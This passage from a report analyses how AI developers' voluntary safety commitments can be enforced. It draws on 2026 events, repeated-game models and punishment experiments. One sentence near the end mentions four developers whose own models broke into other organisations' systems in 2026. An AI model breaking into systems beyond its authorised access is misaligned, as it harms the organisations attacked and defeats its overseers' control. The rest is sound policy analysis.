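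This is plausible, since frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz points out that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so competitors may overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front to improve other developers' practices, which encourages those developers to race on capabilities too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

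The clearest case of a developer matching a rival's stronger commitment is the pledge to admit embedded evaluators. When Anthropic made it in September 2026, OpenAI matched it within hours. No company could have negotiated access to its code and records that quickly, so OpenAI made the pledge before working out the substance. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR about a month after the pledge, and OpenAI announced its four assessments about a month after that, on narrower terms. OpenAI still allowed more outside scrutiny than it had before, which supports Amodei's view that rivals respond to a good example. But a rival can also satisfy public opinion by announcing a commitment and then spend less on carrying it out.

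OpenAI has also tried to lead by example. Altman said in September that the company now writes "safety cases", explicit arguments that a step is safe, before large reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. He hoped other developers would build on the idea. In November the company went further by publishing a measurement that developers usually keep secret.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measures, until they can better understand and monitor their models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving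 open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68.

If rivals published comparable figures, each developer could see roughly how far the others had gone, and a breach of a common limit would be easier to suspect. But OpenAI took its measurements on held-out parts of its internal code, which competitors can't use to test their models. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, scores from different companies probably wouldn't be comparable, since developers also train on different data and divide text into different units.

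A developer could also stay within the limit and still make its models far more powerful. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on perplexity, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training that perplexity doesn't capture.

Pachocki published the proposal on 22 November. According to The Vanguard USA, neither his post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentioned any other developer agreeing to it. Hindustan Times wrote that comparable figures from other companies weren't available. A few days is too short to call this a refusal, especially since publishing such figures would show competitors a company's progress.

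### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, the company wanted more time to protect its technology from theft and make its models behave more reliably. It would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it finished testing.

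Anthropic will also experiment with a waiting period. When it trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop a more powerful successor. The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine the model, so that an unnoticed fault doesn't influence the next one.

Amodei's proposed law would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying on its own. An experiment can reasonably start small, but the gap also gives some idea of how much more a company will accept if the same rule binds its competitors.

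These steps had drawbacks, but they didn't stop the business. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Anthropic had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Competitors can't easily confirm when a rival starts a training run, but METR's researchers at Anthropic are better placed to notice if one began early.

Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. He did not present it as a response to anyone's breach. In a post reproduced by Common Dreams (2026), he described Anthropic's steps "in the hope that they'll be useful to others".

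OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people and asked other leading developers to join OpenAI in a commitment. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control over the future. The statement does not include a matching delay or a waiting period.

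OpenAI did not follow Anthropic on these specific steps, at least that day. It could fairly answer that it had already made a comparable sacrifice in September, when it paused work on its most capable models. The commitment it offered in return is much looser than a six-week delay. A developer can sign it without changing any plans, because it includes no test for when human control has been surrendered.

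The order of the slowdowns in 2026 is only weak evidence that either OpenAI or Anthropic was responding to the other. OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic's pauses were in the news by early September, OpenAI paused again later that month, and Anthropic delayed its next run in November. But both companies had discovered serious problems with their own models that summer, so each might have slowed down even if the other had not.

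### Cutting off access

Withholding access to a model is the most direct sanction one developer can impose on another company. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI models. Cursor makes an AI coding tool, and its new owner, SpaceX, competes with OpenAI through the Grok models.

The decision followed a change of ownership, not a finding about safety. It shows that a developer can threaten a company that depends on its models, but it isn't evidence that developers cut off access to enforce safety promises.

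The threat of losing access to a model would also be weaker against a frontier developer than against a company like Cursor. A business that builds its product on other companies' models can suffer when a supplier cuts it off, though it may be able to switch to another. A frontier developer trains its own models, so losing a competitor's would inconvenience some of its staff without stopping the conduct in dispute. The company that cut off access would lose revenue, and customers who had broken no promise could lose services built on its model.

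If a developer cut off a rival's access over a suspected breach, it would be hard to tell whether the motive was safety or commercial advantage. A developer could make such an accusation just to hurt a rival, and there would be no adjudicator to clear the rival's name. The accusation would be more credible if the developer had published its reasons and the conditions for restoring access.

Refusing technical cooperation as a punishment can make matters worse. If a careless developer asks a rival for help monitoring its agents, a refusal leaves those agents less well monitored. Refusing makes more sense when the help would mainly improve a competitor's products. OpenAI took the opposite approach when it published its perplexity figures, giving rivals commercially sensitive information in the hope that they would reciprocate.

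### Asking the government to act

A developer can also ask the government for rules that would bind its rivals. Amodei's essay proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and the waiting period. Under these principles, regulators could block training or deployment when the risks were unacceptable. OpenAI has said it would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Asking for general laws avoids the awkwardness of accusing a named competitor of breaking a promise.

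A company that asks for regulation may be sincere, may want to burden competitors, or may expect that nothing will pass. Its lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its essays are. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals, but wrote in a post reproduced by Common Dreams that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. He described it as an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

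Bullock says that people at Anthropic describe the October bill as a mistake, but he doesn't find that explanation plausible. Amodei has since promised to make advocating for his five principles one of his top priorities, and he opposes a federal law that would prevent states from going further. Bullock proposed settling the question by writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

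## When the threat of retaliation can keep a promise

Even if nobody can enforce a promise, a developer may keep it because it expects its rivals to retaliate otherwise. Game theorists study such threats with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate, and each would do better in that round by not cooperating.

### The repeated game

In this example, two developers have each promised to finish certain safety tests before training a larger model. Every quarter, each developer either keeps or breaches the promise. The table gives one developer's payoff for the quarter, in points, and the letter game theorists use for each outcome.

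| | Its rival keeps the promise | Its rival breaches |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the promise | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| It breaches | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The numbers are only illustrative. If the game lasts a single quarter, a developer does better by breaching, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the rival keeps the promise, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaches. Both therefore breach and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by keeping the promise.

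If the game continues, a developer that breaches now can lose points later. Let δ (delta) be the weight it puts on the next quarter relative to this one, reflecting both its patience and the chance that the contest will still be going on. With a δ of 0.9, a point next quarter is worth 0.9 of a point today. Let p be the chance per quarter that the rival detects an ongoing breach. After detection, both developers abandon the promise for good and get 1 point a quarter. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. The threat is credible because a developer that kept the promise while its rival did not would get 0.

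The condition for keeping the promise follows in three steps:

1. A breach this quarter gains the developer T − R, or 2 points.
2. With probability p the rival detects it, and the developer then loses R − P, also 2 points, in every later quarter. Losing one point in every later quarter is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on today, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ).
3. The developer therefore keeps the promise if T − R is no larger than p(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

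Rearranging the last line gives the lowest δ at which the threat works:

δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + p(R − P))

The same condition applies to a developer that plans a long breach, because it faces the same choice each quarter until its rival detects the breach. With perfect detection, the condition reduces to (T − R)/(T − P), the standard form that *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) uses.

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold for δ is 1/(1 + p). It is 0.50 if the rival is certain to detect a breach within the quarter, 0.80 if the chance is 25%, and 0.91 if it is 10%. If δ reflects only the chance that the contest continues, then with these payoffs the contest has to last, on average, at least as long as it takes to detect a breach. That is one, four and ten more quarters in these three cases.

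This calculation assumes that a developer cannot infer a breach from its own payoff. Otherwise a developer that got 0 instead of 3 would know what its rival had done, and p would always be 1. The assumption is reasonable if the payoffs are averages and actual results vary for other reasons. A company that loses customers can't easily tell whether its rival skipped safety tests or built a better product. The assumption matters less for a promise to publish something, since anyone can see whether the document was published.

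Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to breach every quarter, neither gains by keeping the promise alone. Each also has to know that the other would retaliate. OpenAI's adjustment clause is the closest real example of such a threat, but it allows OpenAI to respond without committing it to do so. A rival that doubts OpenAI would respond has less reason to fear retaliation.

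### When the race may soon be over

A developer has less to lose from retaliation if the contest may soon be over. Suppose it values a point next quarter at 0.98 of a point now if the contest is still going. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each quarter that somebody wins outright, making the promise irrelevant. Then δ is about 0.88 (0.98 × 0.90), and the threat works only if the rival has at least a 13% chance of detecting a breach each quarter.

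If the chance of an outright win rises to 25%, δ falls to about 0.74 and the rival needs a 36% chance of detecting a breach. At 50%, δ is 0.49, below the minimum of 0.50 needed even with perfect detection. No threat of retaliation can then make the promise hold, because permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment in this game.

The breach may itself decide the race, which makes it even more tempting. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expected cooperation to be harder when winning is worth much more than losing. In the formula, a larger prize raises T, which raises the δ needed for the threat to work.

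Slow detection adds to the problem by giving the cheater a head start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can either race at full speed or keep to the pace of safety research. Each sees the other's progress only after a lag, when the other deploys its model. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival starts racing too. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a six-month lag gives the cheater a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

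In this model, the firms can't sustain restraint when the risk of disaster is low. At intermediate risk, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. At very high risk, they can sustain it at any lag, because a disaster would end the cheater's profits too. An embedded evaluator who tracked a firm's internal progress for its rival could shorten the lag, but none of the arrangements made in 2026 gives rivals that information.

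*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that agree to pause AI development, where either could gain a head start by secretly continuing. A country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts the race. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because 32% of 1.0 plus 68% of 3.2 is just under 2.5. That makes cheating slightly worse than complying on average, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

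"In time" means before the country that is behind catches up. This window shrinks during the pause, from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years, because both countries keep adding computing power. By then, inspectors have to work about twice as fast to deter cheating equally well. In the example, monitoring fast enough to do this costs more than cooperation is worth from about month 19. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative, and companies differ from countries in many ways. But developers that paused together would probably also keep adding chips, so their promise could become harder to keep over time.

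Near-real-time verification would help a great deal. A cheater would then have to gain a decisive advantage extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). The verification methods available in 2026 are much slower than that.

### False alarms

This section has so far assumed that developers retaliate only after a real breach. Proofs that retaliation works often do the same. For example, *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) assumes error-free public monitoring. AI developers have no such monitoring, so some of their accusations will be wrong.

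Suppose both developers keep their promise, but each has a 5% chance per quarter of facing a false alarm. The chance that both get through a quarter without one is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Over eight quarters, it falls to about 44%. So if a false alarm sets off permanent retaliation, two honest developers have about a 56% chance of abandoning their agreement within two years.

False alarms also weaken the threat, because a developer that may suffer retaliation anyway has less to gain from complying. The next table shows how much they raise the lowest δ at which permanent retaliation works. It assumes that when one developer breaches, its compliant rival still has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

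| Chance of detecting a breach per quarter | Lowest δ without false alarms | Lowest δ with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.91 | None is high enough |

In the last row, a breach raises the chance of retaliation that quarter from about 10% to about 15%. Even a very patient developer can expect only about ten more quarters of cooperation before a false alarm ends it. That future is worth about 20 points to the developer, so raising the chance of losing it by 5 percentage points lowers the developer's expected payoff by about 1 point. The breach gains 2 points, so patience isn't enough to deter it when false alarms are this common.

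A shorter punishment does less damage after a mistake. If retaliation lasts two quarters and cooperation then resumes, the same two developers have about ten quarters of cooperation between punishments, so they cooperate about 84% of the time. But a short punishment deters less. With perfect detection and no false alarms, the loss from two bad quarters outweighs the gain from a breach only if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least 0.62, instead of 0.50 for permanent retaliation. With the 5% false alarms, the minimum δ rises to 0.72 for the two-quarter punishment and 0.55 for permanent retaliation.

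Two quarters of retaliation also can't deter cheating if detection is poor. A cheater who is caught loses at most 4 points, so with a 25% chance of detection the expected loss is at most 1 point, which is less than the 2 points gained by cheating. The developers would need a longer punishment, and would then lose more cooperation to every false alarm.

### Punishment when nobody cheated

The 84% comes from a formula that economists developed for cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much its competitors produce, and the price can fall because a competitor overproduced or because demand is weak.

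The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then restrict output again. As a result, price wars sometimes break out "without any firm defecting, simply because of low demand". In one of Green and Porter's examples, a low price sets off a ten-week price war about once a year, so by their formula the firms cooperate 80% of the time.

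In this model no firm ever cheats. The firms know that complying is in every competitor's interest, so they can infer that a low price reflects weak demand. They punish anyway, because if they let low prices pass, each firm could overproduce without risking a price war, and complying would no longer be in its interest. Each firm also has a reason to join in the punishment, since it would lose money by restricting output alone once the others have gone back to competing.

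By the same logic, two AI developers relying on this kind of threat would sometimes have to retaliate even when each believed the other had kept its promise. A company would probably struggle to explain this to its staff or the public, and might well hesitate. A rival that expected it to hesitate would have less reason to comply.

AI developers can target retaliation more easily than the cartel could. The firms in Green and Porter's model could not single out a suspect, so a price war hurt all of them. An accusation about AI safety usually names a company, so rivals could refuse to work with just that company. But if they respond by lowering their own safeguards, they again affect others too.

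Green and Porter also note that the most profitable cartel firms can sustain this way restricts output less than a monopolist would. The firms give up some profit in normal times so they need fewer and shorter price wars. Developers could similarly make a more modest promise. They would gain less by breaking it, so a weaker threat might be enough to make them keep it.

### How much to trust an accusation

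How far a developer should trust an accusation depends partly on how common breaches are. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 cases, and its rival is in breach in 100 of them. The check flags 80% of the breaches, but it also flags 10% of the 900 compliant cases. That produces 80 correct accusations and 90 false ones, so only 47% of the accusations are correct, even though the check is fairly accurate.

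The developer could run a second check before retaliating. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms 64 of the 80 true accusations and only 9 of the 90 false ones. An accusation that passes both checks is right 88% of the time, but the two together catch only 64% of breaches. Independence is also hard to achieve, since two reviewers who read the same redacted report may misread it in the same way.

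*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar approach in which players collect evidence and run a statistical test before they punish. The paper shows that this approach can sustain cooperation between sufficiently patient players even though no single observation proves that anyone cheated. But the test needs repeated observations, and a developer may not have time to collect them if a rival is about to build a decisive lead.

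In theory, players often do better to save a severe punishment for strong evidence than to punish mildly on weaker evidence. Pearce explained in a 1992 passage, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that a rule that triggers punishment more readily is worse at telling good behaviour from bad, which generally makes cooperation less efficient. An AI developer that has only public documents to go on will rarely have evidence strong enough for a severe punishment.

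### What the model leaves out

More than two companies make promises about frontier AI. If any accusation could end the whole agreement, and each of the Accord's six signatories had a 5% chance per quarter of a false alarm, there would be a 91% chance of permanent retaliation starting within two years. Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that competition intensifies as the number of labs grows. In that model, when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

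The two developers in the table are also equals, but real developers seldom are. A promise that slows both may preserve the leader's advantage and leave the other with little to gain, and it lasts only if the more tempted developer has reason to keep it. If the developer that is behind gets 2 points instead of 3 while both comply, it gains 3 points from a breach and loses only 1 in each quarter of retaliation, so it needs a δ of at least 0.75 to keep the promise, even with perfect detection.

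The order of the payoffs is an assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster ends both firms' profits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which mutual safety becomes stable once the risk is high enough. A developer that fears disaster enough may prefer to keep its promise as long as its rival does. It would then need reassurance that its rival will do so more than it would need a threat of retaliation.

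*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh, examines such a case. It cites Amodei's statement in January 2026 that he would prefer to slow down if competitors did too, but found it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the model, if detection is too slow, a firm that stops can't count on its rival noticing and stopping in time, so both may race until disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

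Finally, the payoffs cover only the developers. If both drop their safety tests in retaliation, the table shows each losing 2 points a quarter but omits any effect on the people exposed to less thoroughly tested models. In the cartel that Green and Porter studied, customers pay less during price wars than when the firms cooperate, so retaliation benefits them. With a safety promise, the public benefits while the developers keep it and may be harmed by retaliation, including retaliation set off by a false alarm.

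## Whether punishment by individual rivals helps or harms compliance

The formulas for retaliation show when the threat of punishment could get players to keep a promise, but they assume that players punish only when they benefit from it. People don't always behave this way. In experiments, economists and political scientists have given small groups of volunteers real money and let them fine one another. The fines restored cooperation in some experiments but left everyone poorer in others.

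### Experiments in which fines helped

Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this claim by comparing groups that could make agreements, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could do both.

In each session, eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a shared resource and an alternative that paid a fixed return. Like a fishery, the shared resource paid well at first, but each token earned less as the group put in more. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives the results as a share of the most the group could have earned. The table shows them for sessions with 25 tokens per person per round, which made overuse more tempting than in sessions with 10.

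| What participants could do | Share of the maximum earned | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | −3% |
| Talk face to face before every round | 62% | 62% |
| Pay to fine one another | 39% | No gain |
| Talk once, then pay to fine one another | 85% | 69% |

The negative figure means that people would have done better to leave the shared resource alone. Talking helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce the group's agreements. Participants saw only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who, and could respond only by scolding. A remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make the cheater keep to the agreement again. In the 10-token sessions, talking raised groups from 37% of the maximum to nearly 100%, and people broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions.

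Fines without communication had much less effect. Participants paid 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents, although a purely selfish player would have left that expense to somebody else. But the fees and fines used up all the gains from better behaviour. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later experiment in which agreements raised cooperation but fines did not, with or without an agreement. Ostrom also worked on an experiment in which participants collected tokens in a computer-generated landscape, where communication was more effective than penalties, according to *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

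The best results came from groups that wrote their own rules. Ostrom and her colleagues invited experienced participants back and let them decide whether to have fines, how large the fines should be and how much each person should invest. Four of six groups reached an agreement. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke their rules 4% of the time, while the two groups without an agreement earned 56% and had a defection rate of 42%. The sample is small, and the four groups that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the rules.

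Ostrom found that participants punished readily, even too readily, but did not use grim triggers, the permanent retaliation that in theory makes cooperation easiest to sustain.

An experiment that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002 provides better evidence that people will punish at their own expense. They had 240 students play in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. In half of the rounds, a student could then give up one token to take three from somebody else.

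Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice, which meant a punisher couldn't benefit later from a target's better behaviour. More than 80% of the students still punished someone at least once, and about three-quarters of the fines were imposed by above-average contributors on below-average ones. Contributions rose when fines were possible and fell sharply when they weren't. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports that in an earlier experiment by the same pair, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without fines and 11.5 with them.

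The benefits of punishment may take time to appear. In 2008 Gächter and other colleagues compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that in the long game punishment raised earnings even after subtracting its costs, because people who expected to be fined usually cooperated and few fines were needed. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) question whether this would hold where punishment has lasting effects. Most experiments give everyone fresh money each round, but a hunter weakened by punishment may bring home less food for the whole band the next day. A developer that lost revenue to a sanction might likewise have less to spend on safety the following year.

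### When the target hits back

In those experiments, people who were fined could not directly retaliate. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) added a step in which they could fine the punisher in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without fines.

The 2004 draft of this study covers 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. They played in groups of four, for ten rounds without fines and ten with fines and counter-fines. In the three sessions that reshuffled groups every round, players responded to a quarter of the 136 fines with counter-fines, about two-thirds of which were at least as severe as the original fine.

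Average contributions in these three sessions went from 3.97 tokens without fines to 6.80 with fines and counter-fines, from 3.55 to 2.47, and from 3.24 to 5.83. The draft reports an overall increase of 5%, but these averages imply about 40%, which is not far below the 51% rise in a control session with ordinary fines. The trend over time is more convincing evidence that counter-fines weaken the effect of fines. By the last round, contributions averaged 3.08 tokens in the sessions with counter-fines and 9.25 in the control session, although the control session had only 12 people.

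Talking seems to solve much of this problem too. Andrighetto et al. ran a similar game in which participants kept the same identifiers throughout. Contributions and earnings were higher when participants could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate.

Some people also punish those who have done nothing wrong. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the four-person game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, again for ten rounds with fines and ten without. They called a fine antisocial if its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Such fines were rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In some other cities, including Muscat and Athens, participants punished generous contributors about as hard as free riders.

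With fines available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, and free riders there changed their behaviour less when fined. In some cities, fines didn't raise cooperation.

Revenge explains part of this. Across the whole sample, people who were punished more in one round imposed more antisocial punishment in the next. They didn't know who had fined them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. Ostrom saw the same "blind revenge" in a few of her participants. Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against acts like tax evasion. They concluded that fines benefit a group only where strong norms of cooperation already exist.

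### Fines based on a faulty record

Participants in all of these experiments had accurate information about what their group or its members had contributed. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner tested what happens when that information is sometimes wrong. Students played in groups of three for 50 rounds, choosing in each round whether to contribute. Some groups saw an accurate record. In the others, each contribution had a 10% chance of appearing as a failure to contribute.

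Ambrus and Greiner also varied the fines. Some groups couldn't fine anyone, others could take three tokens from a target for each token they spent, and others could take six. With an accurate record, stronger fines increased contributions and earnings, even after subtracting their cost. With the faulty record, groups with three-token fines earned less than groups with no fines, even late in the game. Six-token fines increased contributions enough to offset their cost, so those groups earned about as much as groups with no fines.

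A moderate sanction was therefore the worst choice when the evidence was unreliable. It hurt and provoked innocent people without deterring enough cheating to make up for this. Rival AI developers are in much the same position, because they have poor information about each other and mostly mild sanctions, such as public criticism. They can also mistake a cheater for an honest developer, an error that the experiment left out.

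### Leaving the punishment to one authority

John Locke argued that punishing wrongdoers is often dangerous for those who attempt it, and that people therefore hand the task to a government. Experimenters have tested this idea on a small scale by transferring the power to punish from the group to a single authority.

In *Gun for Hire* (2012), James Andreoni and Laura Gee tested an automatic rule, called a hired gun, that fined only the lowest contributor in a group. The fine was just large enough that this person would have earned more by matching the second-lowest contributor. Contributions rose because nobody wanted to be last. Groups chose to pay for the rule more than 70% of the time. It raised earnings by between 15% and 40%, mostly because people stopped fining one another.

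For *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman ran an experiment with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. Farmers contributed more when one person in each group had the sole power to punish. The increase was larger when the group had elected this monitor than when the researchers had chosen one at random.

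A central authority avoids the feuds that Nikiforakis observed, because the person punished has no fellow player to retaliate against. The farmers' response to elected monitors also suggests that people comply more readily with a judge they helped to choose. But the authorities in these experiments had exact information about what everyone had contributed, and the hired gun was a formula that nobody could lobby or mislead. An authority working from Ambrus and Greiner's faulty record would also fine innocent people. These experiments therefore support having an adjudicator only if it can get good evidence.

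### A model of pledges in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares two rules for rivals, punishing every developer that takes risks and punishing only those that promised not to. It uses an evolutionary model, in which players copy whichever strategies have been earning more instead of calculating the best move, and the researchers work out which strategies spread. The results come from equations, not from measurements of how any company behaves.

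In the model, two developers race for a prize. A developer that takes safety precautions spends points on them and moves at normal speed. One that skips them spends none and, in the main example, moves 1.5 times as fast, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The prize is worth 10,000 points and takes a safe developer about 100 rounds to reach, so the small income along the way hardly matters.

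Two safe developers finish together and share the prize, which gives each about 50 points per round. If both cut corners, they finish sooner and get about 75 each, unless disaster strikes. A disaster risk of about 33% lowers their expected payoff to 50 each, so cutting corners is better for the pair when the risk is below that.

An individual developer is tempted to cut corners even at much higher levels of risk, because it wins the whole prize if its rival stays safe and gets almost nothing if it stays safe while its rival cuts corners. In the model, unsafe development spreads when the risk of disaster is below about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers therefore cut corners even though both would do better if both were safe.

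Han and colleagues then let developers agree to be safe before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it. There are five strategies:

1. Offer the pledge and keep it, but never punish. If the rival refuses, cut corners.
2. Refuse the pledge, but work safely anyway.
3. Make the pledge and break it.
4. Refuse the pledge and openly cut corners.
5. Offer the pledge, keep it and punish a rival that breaks it. If the rival refuses, cut corners.

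Punishment slows the target down, and the punisher also loses some speed. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing, so the fifth strategy disappears, but the results are similar.

| Risk of disaster from cutting corners | What is best for the two developers | If all risk-taking brings punishment | If only broken pledges do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 33% | Cutting corners | Cheap, strong punishment suppresses risks that would have paid off | Developers refuse the pledge and take the risks openly |
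| About 33% to 78% | Safety, though each is tempted | Much unsafe work continues unless punishment is cheap and strong | Less unsafe work, especially at the lower risks in this range |
| Above about 78% | Safety, which each also prefers | Safety wins | Safety wins |

Punishing only broken pledges does at least as well in most of the cases that Han and colleagues examined. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know the true risk in advance. If the risk is low, developers go ahead without pledging. If it is in the middle range, developers that pledge and punish do better than those that refuse to pledge, because the refusers no longer meet safe rivals they can easily overtake. But where punishing a rival also does a lot of harm to the punisher, some developers pledge and then break their pledge. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a cheater's public reputation could be a more effective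 penalty.

The result for low risks depends on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that cut corners. If a disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize was worth, then by the same arithmetic cutting corners would be better overall only if the risk were below about 17%. A developer whose refusal to pledge looks like honest innovation in the model could then be endangering everyone else.

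The model also assumes that a broken pledge is obvious and that a rival can slow down whoever broke it. Neither assumption holds for AI developers. Among the Accord's signatories, Nvidia comes closest to being able to slow others down, since it sells chips that other developers use for training, but its customers can turn to other suppliers.

### Help or penalties

Scholars of international treaties have argued for decades about whether to punish breaches at all. Countries keep most of their treaty promises even though, as with AI developers' commitments, no court can reliably enforce them.

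*On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments usually mean to comply with treaties, because they negotiate them to suit their interests and because following a settled rule takes less effort than recalculating the advantages each time. Breaches usually result from an ambiguous text, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large changes take. Sanctions do little about these causes, and they are expensive to impose and hard to apply consistently. The paper therefore recommends managing breaches by clarifying what the treaty requires, making each party's conduct more visible and helping those that struggle to comply.

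In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that compliance with treaties was generally high and enforcement rare, but thought this was weak evidence about whether enforcement matters. Governments may mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They can easily keep such treaties without being threatened.

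Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper treaty offers larger benefits if everyone complies, but usually also a larger gain to anyone who cheats. It therefore needs a stronger threat of punishment, just as a larger prize does in the repeated game.

The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same record of compliance. Deciding which is right would require knowing what each party would have done without the promise, and nobody knows that about the companies that made the 2023 White House commitments either.

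The disputes among AI developers offer some support to each side. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is the kind of case Chayes and Chayes had in mind, because a fine would not have clarified OpenAI's ambiguous framework. A company that wants to protect its model weights but lacks the expertise would also benefit more from help than from a penalty.

Anthropic's pause pledge fits the other view better. It was a deep promise with fairly clear wording, and Anthropic had the means to keep it, but it withdrew the pledge because its rivals might not stop too. Clarification and technical help would not have changed that. Shallow promises such as the Accord's may be kept very well without penalties, and a perfect score would then mean very little.

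Management and enforcement can also work in sequence. A rival could first ask what happened and offer help, then impose a sanction only if the breach continued. Delaying the sanction does little harm when the breach was an honest mistake, but it is riskier when a few weeks of undetected training could decide the race.

### From volunteers to AI developers

Nobody has run these experiments on AI developers, and the results apply to them only in part. The groups were about the right size, with three to eight members compared with the Accord's six signatories. However, the students who fined each other were usually anonymous, while a developer accuses a rival in public and the rival can remember it for years.

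For that reason, the counter-punishment result is the most likely to apply to AI developers, especially the four whose own models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Watchdogs and campaigners, which have no models to defend, have raised most of the public disputes over broken promises. Fear of being accused in return would explain the developers' silence, although they may also have lacked evidence or had other reasons.

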